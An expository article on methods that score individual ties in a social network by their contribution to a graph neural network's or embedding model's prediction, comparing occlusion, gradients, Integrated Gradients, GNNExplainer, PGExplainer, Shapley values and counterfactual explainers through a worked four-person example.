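# Attributing a model's predictions to individual ties in a social network

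## Social networks, the models that learn from them, and what a tie's score claims

In research, a social network is a set of people together with a record of which pairs are connected. Each recorded connection is a tie. Machine-learning models can learn from this record to predict facts about the people in it, such as their income or the next person they will contact. Suppose a model predicts that a certain person will vote for a right-wing populist party. To show which of that person's ties the prediction rests on, several methods give every tie a number, called a tie score. Some of these methods work at the scale of a country. In *Population-Scale Network Embeddings Expose Educational Divides in Network Structure*, Lüken, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues (2025) scored the ties of the entire Dutch population for their part in predicting populist voting. Interpreting a tie score requires knowing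 what counts as a tie in the data and how the model uses it.

### People, ties and the adjacency matrix

In an example network of four people, Ana has ties to Ben, Cem and Dia, who have no ties to each other. Each of Ana's contacts has a feature, a number that the model can use, which is 1 if the person voted in the last election and 0 if not. Ben and Cem have a 1, and Dia has a 0. Ana's own voting record is missing, and the task is to predict whether she will vote in the next election.

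An adjacency matrix stores the ties as a square table with one row and one column per person. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if persons $i$ and $j$ have a tie and 0 if they do not. In the order Ana, Ben, Cem, Dia:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&1\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is symmetric because these ties have no direction. A record of who follows whom on social media would give an asymmetric one. Ana's row adds up to 3, the number of Ana's contacts, which network researchers call the degree. The entries can also be weights. *LINE* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2015) defines every edge (the formal word for a tie) as having a positive weight for the strength of the relation.

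A 1 in the matrix means only that some rule for making the data produced a tie. When researchers build a network from phone records, they may keep only the pairs above a certain number of calls, and on social media the platform's recommendation algorithm may influence who links to whom. Bokányi, Heemskerk and Takes (2022), in *The anatomy of a population-scale social network*, describe these problems and use government registers instead. Their network covers the roughly 17.2 million residents of the Netherlands and has about 827 million ties between family members, household members, schoolmates, colleagues and next-door neighbours. They call it a social opportunity structure, which records whom people had occasion to meet, so two colleagues in it may never have spoken. It also has artefacts, such as a peak slightly above 100 in the number of colleagues per person, which comes from how the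 dataset samples workplaces.

Lüken and colleagues call register ties of this kind context-based and contrast them with choice-based ties, such as follows and retweets. The difference matters when reading a tie's score. People may choose whom to follow by political sympathy, so such a tie already carries some information about a vote, whereas a tie between classmates mostly reflects enrolment at the same school in the same year.

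### Graph neural networks: ties as an input

A graph neural network (GNN) takes in the features and the adjacency matrix every time it makes a prediction. It works in layers, and in each layer every person gets a new list of numbers, computed from that person's old list and from "messages" that come from the person's contacts. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme. For tie scores the most convenient notation is the one in Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, which gives each tie a coefficient of its own. Slightly simplified, a layer is

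$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u\in N(v)}c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is person $v$'s list of numbers after $l$ layers, which starts as $v$'s features, and $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s contacts. The function $\psi$ turns a contact's numbers into a message, the coefficient $c_{uv}$ scales the message from $u$ to $v$, and $\phi$ combines the total of the scaled messages with $v$'s current numbers. Training adjusts the parameters of these functions.

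Common GNNs differ largely in the coefficient. In the graph isomorphism network (GIN), the coefficient is always 1, so the layer adds up the messages. If each message is just the contact's feature, Ana's total is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

The graph convolutional network (GCN), from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), uses the degrees at both ends of a tie to scale down each message by $c_{uv}=1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is a person's number of contacts plus one, because the method also ties each person to themselves. Ana has $\tilde d=4$ and each contact has $\tilde d=2$, so each coefficient is about 0.35 and the three messages add up to about 0.71. A simpler normalisation divides by the receiver's number of contacts alone, so each coefficient is 1/3 and Ana's total is the mean, 2/3.

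Attention-based models learn the coefficients. In *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), a small trained function computes a raw value $e_{uv}$ for each contact from the numbers of the two people, and a softmax turns the raw values into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$c_{uv}=\frac{\exp(e_{uv})}{\sum_{k\in N(v)}\exp(e_{kv})}.$$

Ben and Cem have the same feature, so they get the same share. If the raw values were 0 for Ben, 0 for Cem and 1.1 for Dia, their shares would be about 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and Ana's total would be 0.4.

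The effect of Dia's tie depends on the coefficients. Its message is 0, so it changes nothing under the plain sum. Under the mean, it lowers the total from 1, the value for Ben and Cem alone, to 2/3, because Dia still counts in the denominator. With the attention shares above, Dia's tie has the largest coefficient of the three, but its message is still 0, so a large coefficient doesn't prove a large contribution.

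After the last layer, a small neural network with the same parameters for everyone turns each person's numbers into a prediction (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). The first layer brings in information from a person's contacts, and the second adds information from the contacts' contacts, because by then Ben's numbers contain messages from everyone Ben knows. A prediction about Ana can therefore depend on ties between other people. In the register network that Bokányi and colleagues studied, 80% of residents have between 28 and 177 ties, so two layers can take in hundreds or thousands of ties.

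### Node embeddings: ties used up in training

The embedding approach has two stages. First, a node embedding method uses only the ties to learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each person. A separate classifier then predicts the outcome from these vectors.

Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, took their method from language modelling. The algorithm starts a fixed number of random walks at every person, and at each step a walk moves on to a randomly chosen contact. Ben, Ana, Cem, Ana, Dia is a possible walk. DeepWalk treats the walk as a sentence and the people as words, and adjusts the vectors so that each person's vector predicts who else appears within a few steps. With $\Phi(v_i)$ for the vector of the $i$-th person on the walk and $w$ for the size of the window, it minimises

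$$-\log\Pr\big(\{v_{i-w},\dots,v_{i-1},v_{i+1},\dots,v_{i+w}\}\mid\Phi(v_i)\big).$$

Ben and Cem have no tie, but they keep turning up near the same person, so their vectors come out alike.

LINE samples single ties instead of walks, choosing heavier ties more often. It learns two kinds of closeness, direct and indirect. For direct closeness, it models the probability of a tie between $i$ and $j$ as $1/(1+\exp(-u_i\cdot u_j))$, where $u_i\cdot u_j$ is the dot product of their vectors, and training raises this probability for recorded ties. For indirect closeness, it gives similar vectors to people with similar contacts, whether or not they share a tie. Tang and colleagues train the two versions separately and concatenate each person's two vectors.

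The classifier in the second stage can be as simple as a logistic regression, $\hat y_v=\sigma(\beta\cdot z_v+b)$, where $z_v$ is the person's finished vector, $\beta$ and $b$ are fitted weights, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The first stage learns the vectors without using votes. Perozzi and colleagues consider this an advantage because one set of vectors can serve many prediction tasks.

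The split complicates tie scores. The classifier receives only Ana's vector, which has no entry for her tie to Ben that could be set to zero. The tie has instead influenced the values in Ana's vector, Ben's, and those of everyone whose walks crossed it. To find out what the prediction would have been without the tie, one has to learn the embedding again or settle for a different quantity that can be computed from the finished vectors.

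### Predicting a person's attribute and predicting a tie

Both kinds of model can perform node classification and link prediction. In node classification, the model predicts an attribute of a person, such as how they voted, after learning from people for whom it is known. In link prediction, the model estimates whether two people have a tie that is missing from the data or will form one later.

A tie score describes how much a tie contributes to a particular model output, and it is easily confused with the number that link prediction assigns to a pair, which is the probability that a tie exists. A link-prediction model might put the probability of a tie between Ana and Dia at 0.99, while the same tie contributes nothing to the prediction of Ana's vote in a one-layer GNN that adds up messages, because Dia's message is 0. If the output is itself a predicted tie, say between Ben and Cem, the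 scores go to the other ties that led the model to predict it, such as those both men have with Ana.

### Three claims that a tie score may make

An explainer is a method for scoring the ties in a network by their contribution to a trained model's output. For a given network and one of the model's outputs, such as Ana's predicted probability of voting, it assigns a number $s(e)$ to each tie $e$. Users read a larger number as a larger contribution to that output. Some explainers give signed scores, with negative values for ties that lower the output. Message passing handles the tie between Ana and Ben as two arrows, one in each direction, and Di Mauro and colleagues point out that an explainer may score each arrow separately. The output can be a probability or the raw value from which the model computes that probability.

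Suppose the tie to Ben gets the highest score of Ana's three ties. Readers may take the score as evidence about this trained model, about what any model would learn from such data, or about how people come to vote. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions for the variables in an ordinary data table, and they carry over to ties.

The narrowest claim is about the trained model, for example that with these parameters, the tie to Ben contributed most to this output. Such a claim can be true even if the model predicts badly.

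A claim about refitting concerns the training procedure, and to support it one has to train more than one model. Two of the measures that Burk and colleagues implement show what changes. Let $L$ be the prediction error, $Y$ the true outcome, $X_j$ the variable of interest and $X_{-j}$ all the others. One measure keeps the model $\hat f$ fixed and replaces $X_j$ with a shuffled copy $\tilde X_j$. The other trains a new model $\hat f_{-j}$ without the variable:

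$$\text{fixed model:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(X))\big]$$

$$\text{refitted model:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(X))\big]$$

Both measures are averages over a dataset, whereas a tie score usually concerns one person's prediction, but the same contrast applies. Suppose a network has family ties and household ties, and most people live with their family. A trained model may rely on the family ties, in which case scrambling them would make its predictions much worse. A new model trained without family ties could use the household ties instead and predict almost as well.

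A claim about the social world, for instance that people with a contact like Ben are more likely to vote, goes further still. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish an audit, which studies a model for its own sake, from scientific inference, which uses a model to learn about a phenomenon, and they insist that the two "must not be conflated". Their test is whether even the best possible predictor could answer the question. Such a predictor captures how outcomes are associated with the data, but it can't identify causes without further assumptions. Ana and Ben may both vote because similar people form ties (homophily) or because one persuaded the other (contagion), and a perfect forecast of Ana's vote would be compatible with either. Networks add another difficulty because Freiesleben and colleagues develop their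 account for independent observations, and ties between people violate that assumption, as Perozzi and colleagues note.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a researcher should rely on a model for conclusions about the world only after several rounds of auditing it. The claim about the trained model therefore needs to be checked first.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In their work on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be one without being the other. Suppose Dia is Ana's sister, and an explainer gives Dia's tie the highest score. Many people would find that convincing whichever model made the prediction, since families talk about politics. The score is wrong for the model that adds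 up messages, because Dia's message is 0 and the total is 2 with or without it. The same ranking is defensible for the model that takes the mean, because leaving Dia out changes the average by 1/3, while leaving out either Ben or Cem changes it by only 1/6.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the reasons that human annotators marked, or by asking people directly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither approach can measure faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who trusts the reasons given for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

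Tests of faithfulness have to be run on the model itself, and each rests on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that scoring parts of an input separately assumes that the parts contribute independently. In a social network, this holds if a single layer takes a plain sum over ties and nothing nonlinear is applied to the total afterwards. It fails for the mean and for attention, where the contribution of Ben's tie to Ana depends on how many other contacts she has and who they are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will ever be strictly faithful, and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and range of inputs.

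## Scoring ties in a graph neural network

A GNN takes the ties as input for every prediction, so one can change the ties, rerun the trained model and see how the output changes. Most GNN explainers do this in some form. They differ in which changes they make and how they turn the results into scores, so the same tie can rank first under one method and score zero under another.

A variation on the network of Ana and her three contacts brings these differences out. Ben and Cem still have feature 1 and Dia has 0, but the model now outputs 1 if at least one of Ana's contacts has a 1, and 0 otherwise. A GNN can compute this by adding up the messages and capping the total at 1. Now put a gate $\omega_e$ on every tie $e$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the tie's message. A gate of 1 leaves the tie as it is, and a gate of 0 shuts it:

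$$f(\omega)=\min\big(1,\ \omega_{Ben}\cdot 1+\omega_{Cem}\cdot 1+\omega_{Dia}\cdot 0\big).$$

With all gates open, the messages add up to 2 and the output is 1. Either Ben or Cem alone would give the same output.

In a larger network, an explainer can ignore most ties from the start, because a GNN with $L$ layers uses only people within $L$ steps of the person it is making a prediction about. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) calls this part of the network the computation graph, and the computation graph fully determines the prediction.

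### Removing one tie at a time

The simplest score is the change in output when one tie goes missing. This method is called occlusion, and in the notation of He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, it is

$$s(e)=\Phi(v;G)-\Phi(v;G\setminus e),$$

where $\Phi(v;G)$ is the model's output for person $v$ in network $G$. It takes one run of the model on the full network and one more for each tie. The user needs no access to the model's parameters, and the scores have a sign: a tie that holds the output down gets a negative number. Implementations differ in whether a removed tie still counts towards a person's number of contacts.

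Ana's three ties all score 0. Removing either Ben or Cem leaves the prediction at 1 because the other remains, and Dia has no effect on the output. Each score is correct for the loss of that one tie, but together they wrongly suggest that Ana's ties are irrelevant to the prediction. Removing both Ben and Cem would lower the output from 1 to 0. This kind of redundancy is probably common in social networks, where a person's contacts often resemble each other.

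Ties that affect the output only in combination cause the opposite error. If the model required two contacts with a 1, removing either Ben or Cem would lower the output by 1, so their scores would add up to 2 for an output of 1. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only when it forms a cycle with another path.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial\omega_e$, evaluated with all gates at 1, measures how the output responds when the gate on tie $e$ closes very slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, computes this derivative for all ties at once, using about as much computation as one training step. This is far less computation than removing ties one by one, but it requires access to the model's internals.

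Ana's gradients are all 0 because the total of 2 is well above the cap, so a slight change does not affect the output. Ying and colleagues object to gradient methods because of this problem, known as saturation, and add that it is worse for networks than for other data. A tie is either present (1) or absent (0), but the output may change steeply over a short stretch between those values and hardly at all elsewhere. The slope at 1 can therefore be a poor estimate of the effect of removing the tie.

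Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for neural networks in general, follows the slope all the way. It opens all gates together from 0 to 1 and adds up each tie's gradient along the path:

$$s(e)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega_e}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

By the chain rule, the gradients of all ties at a given $\alpha$ add up to the rate at which the output changes there. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, so

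$$\sum_e s(e)=f(\text{all ties})-f(\text{no ties}).$$

This identity, called completeness, means that the scores add up to the whole difference the ties make. For Ana, the total is $2\alpha$. Opening Ben's gate raises the output at a rate of 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 1/2, after which the cap makes the rate 0. Ben's score is therefore 1/2. Cem's is also 1/2 and Dia's is 0, so the scores sum to 1.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen values of $\alpha$, and the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of ties. But most of those runs use half-open ties, which the model wasn't trained on, so its behaviour there may be arbitrary. Completeness also fixes only the sum of the scores. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, compared explainers on two artificial networks where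 they knew which ties decide the label. They measured how often a deciding tie scores higher than a non-deciding one, which would be 0.5 by chance. With a graph attention network as the model, Integrated Gradients reached 0.95 on one artificial network and only 0.62 on the other.

### Learned masks: GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, looks for a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Leaving aside the features, which it can also select, the aim is to find the subnetwork $G_S$ with the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

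$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y,G_S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S).$$

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the model no longer changes, so the task is to find the subnetwork on which the model is most certain of its prediction. Trying them all is hopeless, since $M$ ties have $2^M$ subsets. Ying and colleagues therefore give each tie a gate and learn the gates by gradient descent. With the two penalties that most implementations use, as He and colleagues write them out, the loss is

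$$-\log P(\hat y\mid\omega)+\alpha\sum_e\omega_e-\frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_e\big[\omega_e\log\omega_e+(1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\big].$$

The first term is small when the model with gates still gives its original prediction $\hat y$ a high probability. The second is a size penalty that pulls all gates towards 0. The third is an entropy penalty, which is highest for a gate of 1/2 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each gate towards 0 or 1.

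The gates start at around 1/2. The program runs the model, computes the loss, adjusts every gate slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this 100 to 300 times. It then drops the ties with low values and keeps the connected piece that contains the person. The user chooses how many ties to keep. The program has to repeat the whole process for each person, which was practical in the experiments of Ying and colleagues because their computation graphs had fewer than 100 nodes.

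The step from random subnetworks to gates replaces an average over many subnetworks with a single run on the average subnetwork. The inequality used to justify this holds only for convex functions, and neural networks aren't convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on their experiments, in which the procedure often led to good solutions.

For Ana, the loss has two equally good minima. Shutting Dia's gate lowers the size penalty without hurting the prediction. The gates of Ben and Cem must add up to at least 1 to keep the output at 1, the size penalty keeps their sum from going higher, and the entropy penalty is lowest when one gate is fully open and the other fully shut. The result is therefore either 1 for Ben and 0 for Cem or the reverse, depending on the starting values, so two runs of the explainer can give different results. Either result identifies a set of ties that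 is enough for the prediction, but a score of 0 for one tie is not evidence that it contributes less than the other.

PGExplainer, from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, has nearly the same objective but doesn't learn each gate separately. It trains one small neural network (an MLP) that computes a value for any tie from the GNN's own representations of the people involved. For the tie between $u$ and $w$ in a prediction about $v$,

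$$a_{uw}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([z_u;z_w;z_v]\big),\qquad \omega_{uw}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+a_{uw}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $z$ is a person's list of numbers after the last layer, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The randomness turns the gate into a draw. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches 0, the gate comes out as 1 with probability $\sigma(a_{uw})$ and as 0 otherwise, while a larger $\tau$ keeps it smooth enough for gradients. During training, the program draws gates for many people, compares the GNN's output on the drawn networks with its original output, and adjusts the MLP.

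Once the shared network is trained, explaining a new person's prediction needs no further optimisation. It takes $O(|E|)$ time, where $|E|$ is the number of ties, compared with $O(T|E|)$ for GNNExplainer with $T$ rounds of gradient descent. Luo and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 108 times, not counting the time to train the shared network.

Sharing the MLP also changes the scores. Ben and Cem have the same feature and the same position, so the GNN gives them the same representation and the MLP must give their ties the same value. PGExplainer therefore can't score one above the other by accident. It also draws the gates independently, so it can't ensure that exactly one of the two ties stays. If each gate had an even chance of being open, both would be shut in a quarter of the draws and the prediction would fail, so training pushes both values up.

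The evidence on which of the two works better is mixed. PGExplainer outperformed GNNExplainer in all of the comparisons by Luo and colleagues. Shin and colleagues tested both methods on one of the same artificial networks, but with attention-based GNNs. GNNExplainer scored 0.89 and 0.93 on the two models, while PGExplainer scored 0.83 on one and 0.50, no better than chance, on the other.

### Shapley values over ties

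Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a game among its players. Here the ties are the players and the model's output is what they divide. Start with no ties, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when each tie arrives. A tie's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$s(e)=\sum_{S\subseteq E\setminus\{e\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|E|-|S|-1)!}{|E|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{e\})-f(S)\big].$$

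$E$ is the set of all ties, $S$ is the set of ties that arrived before $e$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the ties in $S$ arrive before $e$.

Ana's three ties can be added in six orders. In the three orders where Ben's tie comes before Cem's, Ben's raises the output from 0 to 1 and Cem's adds nothing. In the other three, the roles are reversed. Averaged over all six orders, Ben's and Cem's ties each score 1/2, and Dia's scores 0. Removing a single tie measures only its effect when added last, with the other ties already in place, so ties that can substitute for each other get no credit.

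Shapley values also satisfy completeness, because in every order the changes add up to the difference between the prediction with all ties and with none. Integrated Gradients gave Ana's ties the same scores, but the two methods can give different scores because Shapley values use every subset of whole ties, whereas Integrated Gradients follows one path on which all ties are equally open.

Shapley values can be negative. If the model that averages the contacts' features outputs 0 for a person with no contacts, Dia changes nothing when she arrives first, lowers the average from 1 to 1/2 when second, and lowers it from 1 to 2/3 when last. Her value is about −0.28, Ben and Cem get about 0.47 each, and the three add up to the output of 2/3. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning*, a study of molecular models, identifies the possibility of negative values as the key difference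 from GNNExplainer, whose gates can't go below 0.

An exact calculation needs a run of the model for every subset of ties. Ana's score takes eight runs, but a person with 28 ties would need about 268 million, and most residents in the Dutch register network have at least that many ties. *EdgeSHAPer* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and colleagues, 2022) therefore estimates the values by random sampling. The method was developed for chemistry, where the ties are the bonds of a molecule and number a few dozen. A simple way to sample is to draw random orders of the ties. Each order takes about as many runs as there are ties. Ben's contribution in a random order is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so 100 orders give a score with a standard error of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders.

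The name "Shapley values" also covers several different calculations. *Machine Learning-Based Diagnosis and Ranking of Risk Factors for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a version that trains a new model for every subset of variables, so its values reflect refitting rather than one trained model. Lamens and Bajorath (2025) found little agreement between methods of calculating Shapley values for the features of molecules, even where the predictions were highly accurate (*Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*). They recommend checking any such explanation against an alternative method.

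### Removing ties in groups

Shapley values account for joint effects by going through subsets of ties, which takes a lot of computation because there are so many subsets. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SeeExplainer, that reduces this computation by sorting the ties into groups beforehand and removing each group as a unit. The paper's motivating example is a nitro group in a molecule, whose bonds have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

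SeeExplainer groups nodes using only the shape of the network. In a network of $n$ nodes, it picks the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the most ties as centres and assigns every other node to a centre by searching outwards step by step. It then tries to split each group in two around its two best-connected members, and accepts the split if the two parts' ratios of ties to nodes add up to more than the whole group's ratio. When no more splits pass, it removes each group and each tie between groups, one at a time, and records the change in the model's output. The explanation is every group and connecting tie whose effect is larger than the average effect of removing a single tie. The grouping takes $O((m+n)\log n)$ steps for $m$ ties, but computing the average requires removing each tie once, so SeeExplainer needs more runs of the model than plain occlusion.

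Chen and colleagues tested SeeExplainer on ten datasets with two types of GNN. They scored each method by the model's output on the explanation alone minus its output on everything else, in percentage points. SeeExplainer scored highest in all twenty comparisons. On a dataset of actor networks, which the model classifies by film genre, it reached 53.6 with one GNN, against 14.9 for the next best method. But all ten datasets involve classifying whole networks, and most consist of molecules or proteins, so the results don't cover predictions about one person in a large network.

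The main risk of fixing the groups without using the model is missing a joint effect, because the method finds one only if the ties responsible for it happen to fall into the same group. Ana's network has four people, so the algorithm picks two centres, Ana and one of her contacts, each of whom has a single tie. If the second centre is Dia, the ties to Ben and Cem fall into the same group, and removing them together lowers the output by 1. If the second centre is Ben, his tie connects two groups, the ties to Cem and Dia are grouped together, and no removal changes the output.

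### The smallest deletion that flips the prediction

A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) searches for the smallest set of ties whose removal changes the predicted class. For Ana, this set is her ties to Ben and Cem. The objective accounts for their redundancy, since removing only one of them would not change the prediction. The method does not score the ties in the set individually.

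The method multiplies the adjacency matrix $A_v$ of the person's computation graph, entry by entry, by a matrix $P$ of zeros and ones, where a 0 deletes a tie. It minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb 1\big[f(v)=f(\bar v)\big]\cdot\mathcal L_{NLL}\big(f(v),g(\bar v)\big)+\beta\,d(v,\bar v).$$

Here $\bar v$ is the person with some ties deleted, $f$ is the trained model, and $g$ is the same model, in which the search adjusts $P$. $\mathcal L_{NLL}$ is the usual classification loss with the original class as the target. The minus sign makes the search move away from the original prediction, and the indicator $\mathbb 1$ removes this term once the predicted class has changed. The last term counts the deleted ties.

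Gradient descent can't adjust entries that must be 0 or 1, so the program adjusts a matrix of real numbers and rounds it in each iteration to obtain $P$. It starts with all ties in place, records every set of deletions that changes the predicted class, and returns the smallest set. The running time is $O(KN^2)$ for $K$ iterations and $N$ people in the computation graph. Lucic and colleagues got the best results with 500 iterations.

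On three artificial networks, the deletions the method found contained between 1.5 and 2.4 ties on average, but it found none for 7%, 21% and 39% of the nodes. The search missed deletions that existed, because random deletion changed the prediction for every node, although it removed 503 ties on average in the densest network. A gradient search can get stuck when the output is flat in every direction with all ties in place, as in Ana's case.

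Lucic and colleagues also removed the ties that GNNExplainer ranked highest. In the densest network, removing the top six left 82% of the predictions unchanged. They find this unsurprising because GNNExplainer looks for ties that are enough to keep a prediction, and other ties may also be enough. If GNNExplainer picks Ben's tie for Ana, deleting it leaves the output at 1.

Some predictions have no counterfactual of this kind. If none of Ana's contacts had a 1, the output would be 0, and only a new tie could raise it. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes several newer methods that can add ties as well as delete them. One is *ATEX-CF* (2026), which bases its search on adversarial attacks, small changes to the input meant to fool a model. Adding a tie may show what would change a prediction, but it can't score the ties a person already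 has.

### Attention weights and the computation tree

Graph attention networks already compute a share for every tie in every layer, which makes the shares convenient to use as scores. Researchers have usually averaged a tie's shares over the layers to get one number. Ying and colleagues object that this gives a tie the same score in every prediction, though it may be essential for one person and irrelevant for another.

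Shin and colleagues think the fault lies with the averaging and propose a correction called GAtt. They draw the calculation for one person as a tree, with the person at the root, the people whose messages arrive in the last layer below, and the senders of the layer before that below them. The same tie can appear in this tree several times. At each place, GAtt takes the tie's share and multiplies it by all the shares on the way to the root, because later layers shrink whatever came through earlier. The score is the sum over all places:

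$$s(e)=\sum_{\text{paths } p \text{ from } e \text{ to } v}\ \prod_{k\in p}c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the share of step $k$ on the path, including $e$ itself.

In the paper's worked example, a two-layer model makes a prediction about node 27, and the tie being scored runs from node 40 to node 27. In the last layer, this tie has a share of 0.25 and leads directly to the prediction. In the first layer it has a share of 0.9, but the message then has to pass through node 27's tie to itself, which has a share of 0.25 in the last layer. The score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Averaging the tie's two shares would give 0.575 and leave out the reduction in the last layer. The calculation multiplies the layers' attention matrices. It has no settings and no randomness, and for 10,000 nodes it ran up to 58 times faster than PGExplainer.

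To test whether the scores reflect the model's behaviour, Shin and colleagues weakened one tie at a time and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On seven real networks, GAtt scores had correlations with this fall of 0.69 to 0.88 for the original graph attention network, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for the averaged shares. For GATv2, a later variant, the GAtt correlations were only 0.03 to 0.27. GAtt was still better than averaging in most of those cases, and it was often good at identifying the ties whose weakening changed the predicted class. Their conclusion that attention-based GNNs are "highly explainable" fits the original network much better than GATv2.

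GAtt scores, like the attention shares they are built from, also don't depend on how each message affects the output. In a one-layer model, GAtt returns the shares unchanged, so Dia's tie in the earlier attention example would rank first with a score of 0.6. Without her tie, Ben and Cem would take over her share and the total would rise from 0.4 to 1. Her tie therefore lowers the output, which a score that is always positive can't show.

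### When the methods agree

As He and colleagues prove, several of these methods coincide under certain conditions. They begin with a GNN that has one linear layer, adds up its messages and chooses between two classes. Each tie then contributes a fixed amount to the output, regardless of the other ties. Removal and Integrated Gradients both return this amount. The mask that optimizes GNNExplainer's objective keeps every tie with a positive contribution and drops the rest, so it shows only whether a tie's contribution is positive. For the model that adds up the features of Ana's contacts, all three methods give Ben and Cem a score of 1 and Dia a score of 0.

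For deeper and nonlinear models, the result applies to one gate at a time. If opening a tie's gate raises the output across the whole range from 0 to 1, the best value for GNNExplainer is 1. If opening it lowers the output across the whole range, the best value is 0. In both cases, GNNExplainer provides no more information than the sign of the gradient, which can be computed in one backward pass. It also doesn't distinguish a tie that counts against the prediction from one that has no effect, because both end up at 0.

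Removal and gradients agree in linear models of any depth if each layer has its own gate for the tie. They can disagree if all layers share one gate. Suppose Ben's message travels to Ana and back to Ben along the same tie in a two-layer model. The shared gate multiplies the message twice, so the output contains $\omega^2$ and the gradient at 1 is 2, although removing the tie changes the output by only 1. With separate gates, each layer's scores also add up to the whole output. He and colleagues extend this to networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, but only on average and only by assuming that every unit is active independently and with the same probability.

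He and colleagues then compared the explainers in practice, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sets of scores in the same proportions. In one experiment, a one-layer model predicted whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The masks from GNNExplainer had a similarity of 0.998 with a rule that gives 1 to every tie with a positive gradient and 0 to the others. When they reran GNNExplainer with the opposite class as its target, it highlighted the evidence against the prediction. The difference between the two masks had a similarity of 0.97 with the raw gradients. On a four-layer model that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infection, the similarity between GNNExplainer and the positive-gradient rule was still 0.85.

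Tests on real data measured how often the main condition holds by moving the gates from 1 to 0 in small steps. Few gradients changed sign along the way in models that classify nodes, but almost all did in models that classify whole networks. The theory is therefore better supported for predictions about a person than for predictions about a whole network.

The theory considers ties one by one, and He and colleagues point out that it may miss dependencies between them. Ana's case has such a dependency. With Cem's gate open, moving Ben's gate has no effect at any value, so its gradient is 0. The result about GNNExplainer requires a positive or negative gradient, so it doesn't apply. Cem's gradient is also 0, yet GNNExplainer keeps one of the two ties. The gradients agree with single removals, but this doesn't show that either is right, because both miss the redundancy.

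### Choosing a method

The methods differ more in how much computation they need when the computation graph is large. The table assumes a prediction with 5,000 ties in its computation graph, which is realistic for a two-layer model on a register network.

| Method | Result | Runs of the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one tie at a time | Effect of losing each tie alone | 5,001 | Outputs |
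| Edge gradients | Effect of weakening each tie slightly | 1, with backward pass | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | Shares that add up to the total effect | 50, with backward passes | Gradients |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | Shares that add up to the total effect | About 500,000 | Outputs |
| GNNExplainer | A small set that is enough for the prediction | 100 to 300, with backward passes | Gradients |
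| PGExplainer | The same, from a rule shared by everyone | 1, after training | Gradients and internal representations |
| CF-GNNExplainer | A small set whose loss changes the prediction | Up to 500, with backward passes | Gradients |
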